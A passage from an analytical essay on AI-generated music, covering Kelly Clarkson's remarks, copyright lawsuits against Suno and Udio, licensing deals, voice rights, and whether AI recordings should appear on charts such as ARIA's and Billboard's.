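This view has considerable merit. Tony Iommi, the guitarist of Black Sabbath, lost the tips of two fingers in a factory accident, so he made himself thimbles and loosened his strings so that he could still bend them. The resulting sound became part of heavy metal. The Carnegie Mellon result also supports this view, since the people without a machine that supplied ready-made ideas wrote the more creative melodies.

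Generators also remove the audible limits of a performer's skill. *I made this (sort of)* (2025), an account by a researcher who makes music with prompts, reports that the most powerful generators could not simulate an unpolished, anxious performance by an unskilled player. Newer models may be able to. But a beginner who asks for a song normally gets an expert's voice, and much of folk and punk depends on people who sang before they were good at it. If they had used a generator, their records would have been smoother, but we would not have heard their own voices.

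The best reply to Farrell is that some limits aren't healthy for music. Randy Travis's illness limited his speech, and it would be odd to call that healthy for his music. Being unable to afford a studio doesn't make someone a better songwriter, and lacking a tune didn't improve Jones's poems. Artists who want limits can also set their own, as a band does when it decides to record live in one room. Having an AI generator on a laptop doesn't prevent this, though it makes giving up easier.

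Farrell's point works best as advice to someone learning a craft. It doesn't give the rest of us a reason to withhold AI from people who would otherwise make nothing.

Richard Randall, the music theorist on the Carnegie Mellon team, says that music is "a verb", something people do. On that view, someone who spends a month on the words and has the software sing them gains much more than someone who just clicks "create" and listens.

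Whether people should be able to make music with AI is a separate question from whether they should have access to an audience. A man who generates a song for his mother's birthday takes nothing from other musicians, but it is different if he uploads 500 songs to a streaming service. In April 2026, Deezer said AI-generated music made up 44% of new uploads, or about 75,000 tracks a day, according to Smithsonian magazine. One can be glad that people make these songs and still object to how some of them are released, which is roughly Clarkson's position.

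### Player pianos, drum machines and Auto-Tune

*In an AI Age, People Still Want the Radio Star*, from the consulting firm Bain, points out that music has thrived through 150 years of disruption, from the phonograph to electric guitars to recording software. That history is reassuring about music as a whole, but less so about any particular group of musicians. Cinema orchestras, for example, lost their work when films gained sound.

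The player piano is the oldest of the usual examples. From the early 1900s, people could buy a piano with a mechanism that read holes in a paper roll and pressed the keys. It replaced the pianist in the room, but people still had to compose the music and prepare the rolls. The bandleader John Philip Sousa warned in 1906 that such machines would stop amateurs from learning to play, and he complained that composers were paid nothing for the rolls. The US Supreme Court held in 1908 that a roll was not a copy of the sheet music, but Congress gave composers a royalty a year later.

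Drum machines replaced the drummer's performance but no other part of the song. In 1982 the central London branch of the British Musicians' Union voted to ban synthesisers and drum machines, which looks mistaken now that musicians have made hip-hop and house with them. But the person using a drum machine normally chooses where each beat falls, and so is responsible for the rhythm.

Auto-Tune replaced even less, since it needs a sung note to work on. It saves singers some retakes, and producers also use its extreme settings as a vocal effect.

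A generator that makes the whole recording does the work of the composer, singer, band and producer. Its user requests a recording and chooses among the results, whereas a drum programmer decides what the drums play. Unlike the player piano, the generator also depends on recordings by musicians it may compete with, often without their permission. Sampling, where producers reuse pieces of old records, is a closer precedent, and LANDR makes that comparison in its release. Musicians came to accept sampling, but only after lawsuits pushed record labels to pay for it.

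History therefore gives decent support to a musician who generates a string part for her own song, since she is using AI much as others used a drum machine, but weak support to songs made entirely from prompts. Composers and labels fought over the player piano and the sampler until there were rules for both, so "absorbed" is a misleading word for the cases that went well.

### "It's not going anywhere"

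Farrell also writes that she is tired of hearing that AI is "not going anywhere". She objects that people who say this talk as though they had no say in a world they are themselves making, and she finds their complacency terrifying.

The phrase "left behind" is common in the music business. LANDR says that "traditionalists risk being left behind", citing the 69% of its survey respondents who used more AI tools than a year earlier. A producer in Tracklib's survey said, "Adapt or get left behind." LANDR sells AI tools, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of its claim.

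Still, a good reply to Farrell is that AI music generators won't go away, so musicians can't plan on a world without them. Anyone can download models such as Meta's MusicGen, and nobody can recall the copies. If one country banned generators, people elsewhere would go on using them. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) reports that nearly two in five releases in July 2026 used AI.

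But that only shows that the software will exist. It doesn't mean that whole generated songs will become normal, that streaming services must recommend them, or that any particular singer has to use the software. People who said in 2000 that free downloads were inevitable were right that file sharing would last, but wrong about how the music business would develop. Record companies had Napster shut down in 2001, and most listeners ended up with licensed services that pay at least something to the people on the records.

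Public feeling has recently moved away from acceptance, though one might expect steady movement towards it if the outcome were fixed. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports Luminate figures in which net interest in AI's use in music fell from -13% to -20% between May and November 2025 (negative figures mean more people were uncomfortable than comfortable). The decline was especially clear among young listeners. The youngest musicians were also the most sceptical group in Muse Group's survey, and fewer than half of them had used AI recently. *Deezer-Studie* (Schwarzkopp, November 2026) describes a survey by Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos in which more people were coming across AI music and scepticism was growing.

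None of this means that AI music will fade, and the young may change their minds. But Farrell is right on the narrow point that we have no reason to welcome something just because it will be around. That is a reason to make rules for it, and Clarkson uses it that way herself when she immediately adds that people have to be able to tell the difference.

### Where other artists stand

Other well-known musicians have also welcomed AI. In August 2026 WDZZ's *Dr. Dre Says AI Is Becoming Part of His Music-Making Process* (2026) reported that the hip-hop producer was embracing AI as another creative tool in the studio. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the singer Teddy Swims had praised AI tools for saving artists time and had considered reworking a generated song to sound like him. *Def Leppard’s Phil Collen Weighs in on the Growing Debate Over AI* (Piner, 2026), which appeared two weeks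 after Clarkson's episode, reports that the guitarist argued that artists need to embrace the technology. In November the rapper and songwriter KaMillion said that she isn't against AI songwriting because technology can't replace human creativity (Gibson, 2026, *KaMillion Reveals Why She Isn't Against AI Songwriting*). She might change her mind if that prediction proved wrong.

Other musicians refuse to use AI. Madonna told *Vogue Italia* that using it is "the opposite of making art" and that it keeps artists from "taking risks", according to Paste's *Madonna speaks out against the use of AI* (June 2026). Her objection is close to Farrell's case for limits. Olivia Rodrigo went further a week after Clarkson's episode. "I would never use AI in any of my music," she told *The Hollywood Reporter*, calling it a "hard line" (Cowen, 2026, *Olivia Rodrigo Will 'Never' Use AI in Her Music*). She gives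 no reason in the lines Cowen quotes. She presumably means AI-generated music. Taken literally, her rule would also forbid an engineer from using AI to clean up a noisy vocal, and she would have trouble knowing whether one had.

The country singer Miranda Lambert is in between. She finds AI in songwriting rooms terrifying and is sceptical about bringing it into her own, but is trying to stay open-minded, according to Taste of Country's *Miranda Lambert Admits A.I. in Music Is ‘Terrifying’*, which draws on an October 2026 interview.

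The evidence is too weak to support Catlin's description of Mary J. Blige as an artist who, unlike Clarkson, stepped back from AI. At the start of September 2026, Suno released an advertisement, filmed to look like a candid studio session, in which somebody showed Blige what its software could do. People online reacted badly, and Suno soon withdrew it, citing her discomfort and saying that it had made the deal with a person who falsely claimed to represent her. Stereogum's *Suno Pulls Reviled Mary J. Blige Ad, Claims They Were Misled* (2026) noted on 4 September that Blige had made no statement of her own, so the public knew of her objection only through Suno. Giacomazzo (2026), in *Mary J. Blige Caught in Another Ad Mess*, recalls that Blige also blamed "bad representation" for a Burger King commercial in 2012. She may dislike AI music, or she may dislike appearing to endorse a product without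 having agreed to it.

Clarkson also welcomes AI, but for different reasons from the others. Dre and Swims talk about their own work in the studio, while she talks about fun and what other people will make. Her one detailed example is designing her property. In these reports, no one else who welcomes AI attaches her condition about the charts.

Stars' interviews may also be a poor guide to what happens in studios. In *'You Are Somehow a Villain If You Use It'*, Bova (2025) interviewed Helmuts Bems, the head of Sonarworks, about producers who use AI but keep quiet about it. Bems sells equipment to these producers and has no reason to insult them, and his account agrees with what songwriters have told *Billboard*'s Kristin Robinson off the record. If he is right, public enthusiasm like Clarkson's is rarer than private use, and the reaction she got will not have encouraged others to admit using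 AI.

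## Permission and payment for the recordings that AI is trained on

Suno's software can sing Telisha Jones's poems only because the company trained it on recordings of other people singing. Suno did not ask permission for the recordings it used to train its early models, and several owners of those recordings are suing it. On the podcast, training on copyrighted art came up shortly before Clarkson called for a "regulation of respect".

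The record companies also use the word "respect" in court. In UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), they ask that Suno "respect the creators whose works allow it to function", and they recommend licensing as a way to ensure "proper respect for copyright owners". But the creator of a recording often isn't its copyright owner. A singer who signs with a big label usually gives it the rights in her recordings, so an AI company could satisfy the label without contacting the singer.

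A musician who wants respect might want to be asked for permission, paid, credited or given control over her voice, and she could get one without the others. A label could take money for a recording that she never wanted in a training set. An AI company with a licence for every recording could still let people imitate her voice. Credit gets the least attention, and executives who announce licensing deals talk about revenue and choice instead. It is also hard to see how credit would work, since a generated ballad reflects patterns from a huge number of recordings.

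### From a YouTube video to a trained model

According to the labels, Suno downloads whole recordings, cleans them up, and copies them again in a format the model can use before training starts, much as Meta did for MusicGen. The labels' main claim is about these copies, so it doesn't depend on whether any Suno song resembles one of theirs.

They also object to how Suno got the files. YouTube lets people play a video but hides the file's address behind a code that it keeps changing, known as the "rolling cipher". The program YT-DLP can work out the address and save the file. In its answer to the complaint, Suno (2026) admits that it used YT-DLP to get training audio from YouTube and that it trained on tens of millions of recordings. It had already conceded that these "presumably included" recordings the labels own, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno asks court to block UMG and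 Sony from expanding copyright lawsuit*.

Suno disputes the legal meaning of those facts. Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025) reports Suno's argument that the labels were confusing "accessing" songs with "copying" them. The distinction matters because US law forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a work, but not one that only prevents copying. Anyone can watch a YouTube video without a password, so it isn't obvious which kind of lock the cipher is.

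It is also unclear whether the finished model contains copies of songs. The labels gave Suno the lyrics of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" and a description of 1950s rock and roll, without naming Berry. Suno produced 29 songs in his style, some of which closely followed his melody. The lyrics made this easier because they suggest a rhythm, but the labels did not supply the tune. Another Suno song opened with the audio signature of the producer CashMoneyAP, although the prompt never mentioned him, which is hard to explain unless his records were in the training data.

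The labels offer these songs as evidence of copying but do not claim that the songs themselves infringe their rights. In the United States, copyright in a recording covers only the actual recorded sounds, so anybody may record a soundalike. Songwriters have wider protection because they own the tune and the words, no matter who performs them.

### The argument over fair use

Suno's main defence is fair use, a rule of American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

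Suno describes its copying as "a back-end technological process, invisible to the public", used to create a new product that it says infringes nothing. Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training* quotes Suno's chief executive, who said in 2024 that the technology was "transformative" and not designed to "memorize and regurgitate" existing music. Defenders of this view often compare the model to a student who listens to thousands of soul records, then writes a soul ballad and owes the singers nothing for what she learned.

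The labels answer on all four fair use factors. They say that Suno copied music to make more music for the same listeners, that songs are at the core of what copyright protects, and that Suno took whole recordings. This last point is weaker than it looks. The labels support it by quoting the Google Books case, but Google won that case after scanning entire books, because its users could see only snippets.

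Most of the disagreement is about the market for licences. The labels say they lose licence fees when an AI company takes recordings without paying. Suno's supporters can reply that this argument is circular, because the labels lose a fee only if Suno needed permission. But other AI companies now pay for such licences, so the market does at least exist.

The labels also argue that generated songs will crowd out human ones, even if no generated song copies a particular record. Lawyers call this market dilution, and it is an unusual argument because copyright normally protects a song from being copied, not from competition. A thousand new songwriters would also compete with Clarkson, and she couldn't sue them for having listened to her. Suno differs from them in scale. Its $24 monthly plan allows 2,000 songs, at just over a cent each, which is more than a person could write in a month. Reasonable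 judges could disagree about whether that difference should change the law, which is the hardest question in the case.

### What courts have decided so far

No judge has yet ruled on fair use in the labels' case against Suno, so lawyers look to earlier cases about text. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware decided that Ross Intelligence had no fair-use defence for training on Thomson Reuters' legal material. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes this as the first American ruling on fair use and AI training data. But Ross was building a rival legal research service, and its software did not generate new works for an audience.

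Two California rulings in June 2025 instead favored the AI companies on training, but both contain points that could help the labels. One judge decided that Anthropic could train its chatbot on books under fair use but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then settled with authors for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 06 2026* (2026). The other judge ruled for Meta because the authors had too little evidence of harm, but he thought market dilution could defeat fair use in many other cases. The labels have since added a claim about how Suno obtained its files, and they are gathering evidence on dilution.

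The US Copyright Office's guidance, which judges don't have to follow, also tends to support rights holders when a model's products compete with the works it was trained on. Dynamoi's *AI Fair Use Rulings Give Music Labels New Ammunition vs Suno* (2025) reports that independent artists cited this guidance when they sued.

In the most important music ruling so far, the Munich Regional Court largely sided with GEMA against Suno on 31 July 2026. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued over six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". According to the law firm CMS, Suno argued that its model holds only mathematical patterns, that GEMA's own prompts were mainly responsible for the results, and that fair use covered the training.

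The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found four infringements. Suno had copied the songs for training in the United States, its model had memorised them, Suno had offered that model to the public, and the model's output reproduced the songs. The judges spent 30 pages on American fair use before rejecting the defence. They also compared the model to an MP3 file, which loses some of the sound but still reproduces the song.

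The MP3 comparison suits these six songs because they are famous. Models memorise songs that appear many times in the training data much more readily than songs that appear once, so an obscure singer might struggle to get a model to reproduce her own track. A British court had reached the opposite view of memorisation in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which was about pictures. The Munich judgment is not final. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, notes that the amount of any damages is also undecided.

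### The cases still open

The labels' first suit against Suno names 560 recordings. In August 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused to let them add about 61,000 more and suggested a separate case, which they filed in September (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). Suno has asked the court to pause the second case until there is a fair-use ruling in the first. Under the schedule in PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), that ruling is very unlikely to come before the summer of 2027.

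| Dispute | What it is about | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony v. Suno, first suit | Training on 560 recordings, and downloads from YouTube | Final motions due by 22 June 2027 |
| Universal and Sony v. Suno, second suit | The same conduct, with 60,202 more recordings | Suno asked for a pause on 30 October 2026 |
| Sony v. Udio | Training, with 30,117 recordings in a second suit | Open |
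| Tony Justice and others v. Suno | Independent artists' songs | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss on 20 August 2026 |
| GEMA v. Suno, Munich | Six songs | GEMA largely won on 31 July 2026, but the judgment is not final |
| Koda v. Suno, Copenhagen | Songs by members of Denmark's royalty society | Filed in November 2025 and still open in September 2026 |

The number of recordings in the second suit matters because American courts can award damages per work. The labels asked for $150,000 per recording in 2024. At that rate, 60,202 recordings would cost Suno about $9 billion, more than the $5.4 billion at which investors valued the company in June 2026. Suno argues that any infringement was innocent, which could reduce the damages to $200 per recording, or about $12 million. At Anthropic's settlement rate, the total would be roughly $180 million. Because the possible damages vary so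 widely, both sides have good reason to settle before a judge decides.

Tony Justice is a full-time truck driver and country singer whose song "Last of the Cowboys" has more than 8 million streams. He wants to sue on behalf of independent artists whose music has been on streaming services since 2021, but the court has not yet approved them as a class. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno* explains that he goes further than the labels by also claiming that Suno's *output* infringes his rights. He has not identified any Suno song that copies his own. He listed about 100 that resemble other people's songs, and Judge Saylor found it plausible that the same had happened to his. The ruling lets him start gathering evidence, but he will eventually need to find a Suno song that copies one of his.

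The publisher Round Hill sued in August for damages that it says could exceed $1 billion, and Canada's SOCAN sued in September. Chen (2026), in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*, reports that groups owning rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music sued in November.

### How the licensed services work

Some big rights holders have settled. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025) reports that Warner dropped its case against Udio in November. Warner then made a deal with Suno. Udio has since signed Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt. Suno has signed the music company BMG and the distributor Believe, which was still blocking songs made with Suno in April 2026.

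An authorised AI service is a generator that has the rights holders' permission for the recordings it was trained on, and some chart publishers require that permission. Suno says its v6 models, launched on 9 September 2026, meet that description. Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, says in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) that the company trained v6 from scratch, without data from Universal or Sony, and retired the older models. Warner chose which of its music to provide.

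Universal and Sony don't accept this. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports their argument that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. Suno's own account shows one way this could have happened. The service makes two versions of every song, and the company uses data on which version people prefer to improve its models. Brody told Axios that v6 also draws on lessons from the earlier models (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026). If some of the preferences came from listeners to those models, v6 benefits indirectly from the disputed recordings, even if Suno never trained it on any of them. It seems a stretch to call that copying, but "from scratch" would then be a generous description of how Suno built v6.

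The two services differ most in what users can do with a finished song. Udio is what the industry calls a walled garden, where users can play their songs but can't download them or release them elsewhere. Universal favours this arrangement because it keeps those songs from competing with Universal's artists on Spotify. Suno lets paying subscribers download a limited number of songs each month and has promised to mark its audio so that others can identify it. Someone like Jones, who wants to release records, would therefore need Suno or a similar service.

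Suno pays its partners a portion of its revenue, and they decide how to divide it among artists. Brody would not tell Axios how large the portion is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Suno paid out a fifth of $300 million a year for a catalogue of 10 million recordings. An equal split would give each recording $6, before the label took its part. If the label divided the money by popularity instead, stars would get most of it and many other artists close to nothing. Suno's percentage, Warner's method of division and Udio's rates are not public, so an artist cannot work out what her label's deal is worth to her.

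### Control over a voice

A licence for a recording doesn't determine who may imitate the singer. Copyright protects what she recorded, but the sound of her voice falls under privacy and publicity laws, which vary by state. In testimony to the US Senate, Kyncl (2024), who runs Warner Music Group, called for a strong federal right in a person's name, likeness and voice.

The songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists sued Suno on 1 September 2026. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, reports that the Chicks and 15 others joined in November. The artists rely on publicity laws in 14 states and Puerto Rico, and on an Illinois law on biometric data such as voiceprints. They argue that a label can license a recording but not the artist's identity along with it.

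The group says v6 still accepts artists' names. The prompt "Franz Nicolay" produced folk-punk with an accordion, and "Willie Colón" produced trombone salsa with Colón's name in the lyrics. Suno replies that it turns names into general descriptions of music. That could well explain the accordion, since "accordion-led folk-punk" fairly describes Nicolay's style, and nobody owns a style. It doesn't explain how Colón's name got into the lyrics. As Houghton describes them, neither example shows that Suno copied either man's voice.

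Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss the case because the artists had replaced the complaint that the motion challenged, so the ruling shows little about who is right. Houghton reads too much into the ruling by treating it as a sign that Suno is in legal trouble.

### Whether a label's consent is enough

Clarkson's recordings illustrate why artists worry. She made her early hits, including "Since U Been Gone", for RCA, a label owned by Sony, which is still suing Suno. Atlantic, a Warner label, released her albums between 2017 and 2023. Warner chose the recordings for v6, but reports of the launch don't name them, so it isn't clear whether hers are included or whether anyone asked her.

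Warner promised that artists would have "full control" over the use of their voices and songs in new AI music. Engadget's *Warner Music drops lawsuit against AI music platform Suno* noted that Warner did not explain how this would work. Complete Music Update's *Suno picks up Songkick as part of AI licensing deal* interprets this to mean that Warner will ask artists before Suno puts their voice or likeness in a song, and that songwriters will control AI remixes of their work, but that Warner will not ask for consent otherwise. Under that interpretation, a singer can stop Suno from offering her voice but can't keep her records out of the training data.

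Musicians' organisations noticed the same gap at Universal. Complete Music Update (2025) reports that the Council of Music Makers, a British alliance, welcomed the company's promises on voice and likeness but was unhappy about what they implied for everything else. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports that the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued the two labels in June 2026 over money from their AI settlements. So some of the people who play on the records are fighting the labels for a share, even where the labels have obtained permission and payment.

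The labels can reasonably reply that they paid for many of these recordings and own the rights, so legally the decision is often theirs. Asking every session player on millions of tracks would take years, and meanwhile AI companies would go on training without paying anyone. Kyncl called this the moment to "shape the business models, set the guardrails". Music Business Worldwide's *Suno will be reading Robert Kyncl's new blog post very closely* lists his conditions for any deal: licensed models, terms that reflect the value of music, and an opt-in for names, images, likenesses and voices. Artists seem better off with these deals than with the free downloading that came before.

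But Universal and Sony themselves accuse Suno, in their complaint, of weakening artists' right to decide whether new uses of their work fit their "aesthetic and personal values". A singer who hates AI music loses that choice whether Suno takes her record from YouTube or her label provides it, though she may at least get some money if the label provides it.

Companies can also ask artists for permission. BMG's deal with Suno is opt-in for both artists and songwriters, and it also settles Suno's past use of their music. Believe includes only participating artists and labels. These companies may license fewer recordings than Warner, but Brody says much of what makes a model better is "not the data it is trained on". If he is right, Suno could leave out the singers who say no without making its model much worse.

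## Whether AI recordings should compete with human ones on the charts

Licences could settle the dispute over training data and leave Clarkson's complaint untouched. If Suno had asked and paid every singer it learned from, she would presumably still object to seeing an AI artist ranked against people. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A chart is a contest.
2. A contest is fair only if the entrants are of a comparable kind.
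3. AI artists are not comparable with human ones.
4. So AI artists should not compete with humans, and should have a chart of their own.

The premises support keeping AI artists off the human chart, but not giving them a separate one. Clarkson bases that part of her conclusion on her other view, that AI is welcome in music.

### Robots at the Olympics

Clarkson's comparison with robots at the Olympics supports the second premise best. People watch the javelin to find out which person throws best, and a machine that throws 300 metres doesn't help them find out, however well engineered it is. Chess already separates humans from machines in much the way Clarkson wants for music. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and no human now has a chance against a good program. Human tournaments forbid players to use the programs, which have their own championships, and people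 still enjoy watching humans play.

The javelin comparison is weaker on who would win, which Clarkson thought obvious. The winner is obvious in javelin because the result depends only on measured distance, but a song climbs a chart only if people choose it or somebody fakes the numbers. A generator works faster than any band, but listeners don't choose songs by how quickly they were made.

*American Idol*, which Clarkson won, may be a closer comparison than the Olympics. Viewers voted for the winner, so it was a popularity contest, as a chart arguably is. It still had rules about who could enter, and nobody would have thought it fair for a contestant to mime to a synthetic voice. So a public vote doesn't mean that anything should be allowed to compete. But everyone knew that *American Idol* was a singing contest, while it is much less clear what a chart is judging, or whether it is a contest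 at all.

### What a chart is for

ARIA (2026) states in its Code of Practice that the purpose of Australia's official charts is to "accurately report on music consumption in Australia". The charts "rank the popularity of recorded music", and the Code's statement of purpose does not mention merit or effort. On this account, if the country's fourth most popular song has a synthetic singer, a chart that omits it and ranks the fifth song fourth is inaccurate.

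Victoria Oakley, IFPI's chief executive, however, said that official charts "do more than just track sales; they celebrate human artistry and endeavour" (IFPI, 2026). If she is right, it is a mistake to rank an AI recording No. 1, even when the count is correct.

ARIA's leaders want the charts both to measure what people listen to and to promote the music ARIA represents. When ARIA (2026) announced its rule against wholly AI-generated tracks, its chief executive, Annabelle Herd, promised that the charts would remain "a transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes". She also said that a chart that "rewards unlicensed AI output" would undercut the music ARIA exists to represent. *'I'm Not About Promoting That Music'* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that a week later she told an industry panel more bluntly that "the ARIA charts are not for AI music". That statement makes sense only if a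 chart place is a kind of promotion, since a pure measurement wouldn't favour any kind of music.

In practice, a place on the charts is promotion. ARIA gives awards for No. 1 records and can ask for them back. Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW* reports that Suno was advertising in late 2025 that a song made with its software could end up on the charts. People compete for these places whatever the chart publishers intend, so Clarkson's first premise is true enough, even if ARIA's statement of purpose doesn't mention a contest.

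Charts have never been plain measurements either, though some of their rules make the count more accurate. If a fan buys four vinyl copies of an album at once, ARIA tries to count only one, because it wants to know how many people wanted the record. *Billboard* had stopped counting albums bundled with merchandise by October 2020, two years after Nicki Minaj complained that Travis Scott had used a bundle to stay ahead of her. Berry tells that story in the opinion column *Billboard's AI music problem is obvious*, while calling for *Billboard* to keep AI out.

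Other rules exclude music that people do play. Since September 2025, ARIA's main charts have covered only music from the previous two years, apart from a few old songs that suddenly become popular again. ARIA (2025) created separate "On Replay" charts for everything older. *Billboard* tightened a similar rule for the Hot 100 a month later. APR's *After months of the same songs on the Hot 100* (2025) reports that a song now normally leaves the chart if it falls below No. 5 after 78 weeks, or below No. 10 after 52. After 78 weeks, a song can therefore be removed while it is still the seventh most popular in America.

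These rules weaken the objection that a chart without AI recordings would be inaccurate. Few people would accuse ARIA of hiding old songs, because its rules explain what the main charts cover. A list of the most popular *human* recordings could likewise be accurate. It would be misleading only if the publisher presented it as a measurement of everything people listen to, as Herd did.

### AI recordings that have charted

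*Billboard* had counted at least seven AI or AI-assisted songs on its charts by mid-November 2025, according to FOX 29's *Walk My Walk* (2025). The most famous, "Walk My Walk" by the AI artist Breaking Rust, reached No. 1 that month on Country Digital Song Sales, which made it the most-downloaded country song in the United States. But few people still buy downloads. Backstage Country (2025) reported estimates of around 3,000 sales, and about a thousand are enough to appear on the chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). At $1.29 a download, a common price, 3,000 sales would cost less than $4,000. Many people could afford to buy a song the top place at that price, though this doesn't show that anyone did.

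Xania Monet has done better, because several of her chart positions reflect more than downloads. Besides appearing on the radio and Emerging Artists charts, she reached No. 3 on Hot Gospel Songs and appeared on Hot R&B Songs. The last two results come from *AI Artists Just Crashed the Billboard Charts* (giacomo.mov, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells AI music videos. Monet's manager, Romel Murphy, who has an interest in reporting a high number, said that 1.6 million fans a week were listening to one of her songs.

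An AI recording became a radio hit in Australia. The producer Josh Fawaz released a dance version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums. *AI Madonna rework was #1 on Australian radio charts* (Waworuntu, 2026) reports that it led the national airplay chart for four weeks and had more than 38 million Spotify streams by July. *Australia bans AI-generated music* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that it reached number two in May on the top 20 chart of singles by Australian artists, and was still fourth on 25 August, after 16 weeks. Mixmag (2026) also gives its peak as number two but calls the chart "the Australian singles chart", which could be mistaken for the country's main chart.

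Only 20 Australian records fit on that list, so Fawaz's song took a place from another local act every week. It may have displaced them more on the radio, because commercial stations have to play a quota of Australian music. The Music's *Australian Commercial Radio On AI Music* reports that the song made up a quarter of daytime Australian plays on key stations. His success shows that many listeners will accept a synthetic voice, but it isn't evidence that a generator can write a hit, because Madonna and Patrick Leonard wrote "Like a Prayer" in the 1980s and it was a worldwide hit long before his version.

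In November 2026, the South Korean ballad "Did You Dream of Being an Adult?", by the AI artist MEOMURU, held No. 1 for three days on the Top 100 of Melon, a major Korean music service, beating new releases by idol groups with very devoted fans. According to The Korea Daily's *AI music — '0 Copyright Fee' AI Track Claims #1 on Melon Chart* (2026), AI made the melody, arrangement and vocals. Two experienced ballad producers, Lee Seok-min and Choi Sung-hyuk, devised the lyrics and overall direction. The song first spread as background music in short online videos, so it doesn't seem to have needed an existing fan base.

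AI recordings took longer to reach the Hot 100. In November 2025 "I Run", by a virtual act called HAVEN, apparently had enough points to enter in the low 60s, but *Billboard* left it off the chart. DJROBBLOG (2025) at first interpreted this as a stand against AI, then added a statement from *Billboard* attributing the decision to a legal dispute.

The first AI-generated song on the Hot 100 seems to be "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin. It had reached No. 58 by early August 2026, according to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026). Flexin had denied for months that AI made the song. Then the producer Medasin showed how easily he could reproduce its voice with the generator Treblo, whose own detection tool rated the recording "Very likely Treblo". Catlin (2026), in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer*, reports that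 Flexin eventually admitted to using AI but insisted that AI had nothing to do with the recording process. Medasin believes that Flexin layered his own voice over a generated one.

A rule that moved AI artists to another chart would have left "Rubberz" on the Hot 100, because Flexin is a human rapper who already had a career. Fawaz would have kept his place too. If Clarkson wants to protect the chart places that matter most, she needs a rule that sorts recordings instead of artists.

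### Whether AI has an unfair advantage

The third premise, that AI artists aren't comparable with human ones, could mean that AI artists have an unfair advantage, most obviously speed. Suppose, to invent a figure, that any new song has a 1 in 100,000 chance of charting. A band that releases 12 songs a year would have about a 0.01% chance of a hit that year. Suno's $24 plan allows 2,000 songs a month, or 24,000 a year, and somebody who released them all would have about a 21% chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.99999^24,000).

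That gives the person who releases the songs a huge advantage, but each song still has the same one chance in 100,000 as each of the band's. The calculation also overstates the bulk producer's advantage, because songs usually need promotion to chart and nobody can promote 24,000 of them.

Deezer's figures suggest that uploading AI tracks in bulk doesn't win many listeners. Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* reports that Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, and that on peak days they made up more than half of new uploads. Yet such tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer also says that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If 85% were still fraudulent and AI tracks had a 2% share, their genuine plays would make up 0.3% of all streams.

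This comparison is a little unfair to AI, since people spend much of their listening time on older music, and most new songs by humans also get very few plays. But if listeners preferred generated songs as reliably as a robot could outthrow an athlete, the share would surely be higher. The generators are improving quickly, and MEOMURU's ballad is a reason not to assume the share will stay this low.

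Generated vocals are also cheaper, at a few cents each, than a studio session with a good singer. That is bad for singers who live on session work, but it doesn't give the recording an advantage with listeners, who pay the same subscription whichever song they play. Artists on a chart have never had equal budgets. Clarkson has had professional songwriters, skilled producers, a label's marketing department and a large following. If fairness required similar resources, the charts would have to separate her from teenagers who record in their bedrooms.

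AI artists have some disadvantages too. They can't easily tour, and Spotify said its new verification badge would not be available at launch to profiles that appear to represent mainly AI personas. The Korean royalty society would not register MEOMURU's No. 1 song, so its producers can't collect songwriting royalties on it.

Berry thinks the help human stars get is different in kind from AI's. A singer who uses Auto-Tune is still singing, he argues, and a songwriter who helps her is another human being. Such help amplifies a talent that is usually there already, whereas AI generates abilities that aren't. This is a fair description of somebody who types one line and clicks "create", but it is less fair to Telisha Jones, who was writing poems before she used a generator, or to Lee and Choi, who had made ballads for mainstream artists. The argument may also count against human stars, because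 one who can't write songs is borrowing an ability she lacks whenever she buys a song.

Berry is more convincing about the singing. On a record with a synthetic lead vocal, nobody gave the performance that most listeners notice first. That is a difference in kind, however many copies the record sells. Clarkson therefore doesn't need to assume that the robot would throw farther, and her argument is stronger without the "Oh, I wonder". A baseball league wouldn't let even a slow pitching machine play, because the game is for people who pitch.

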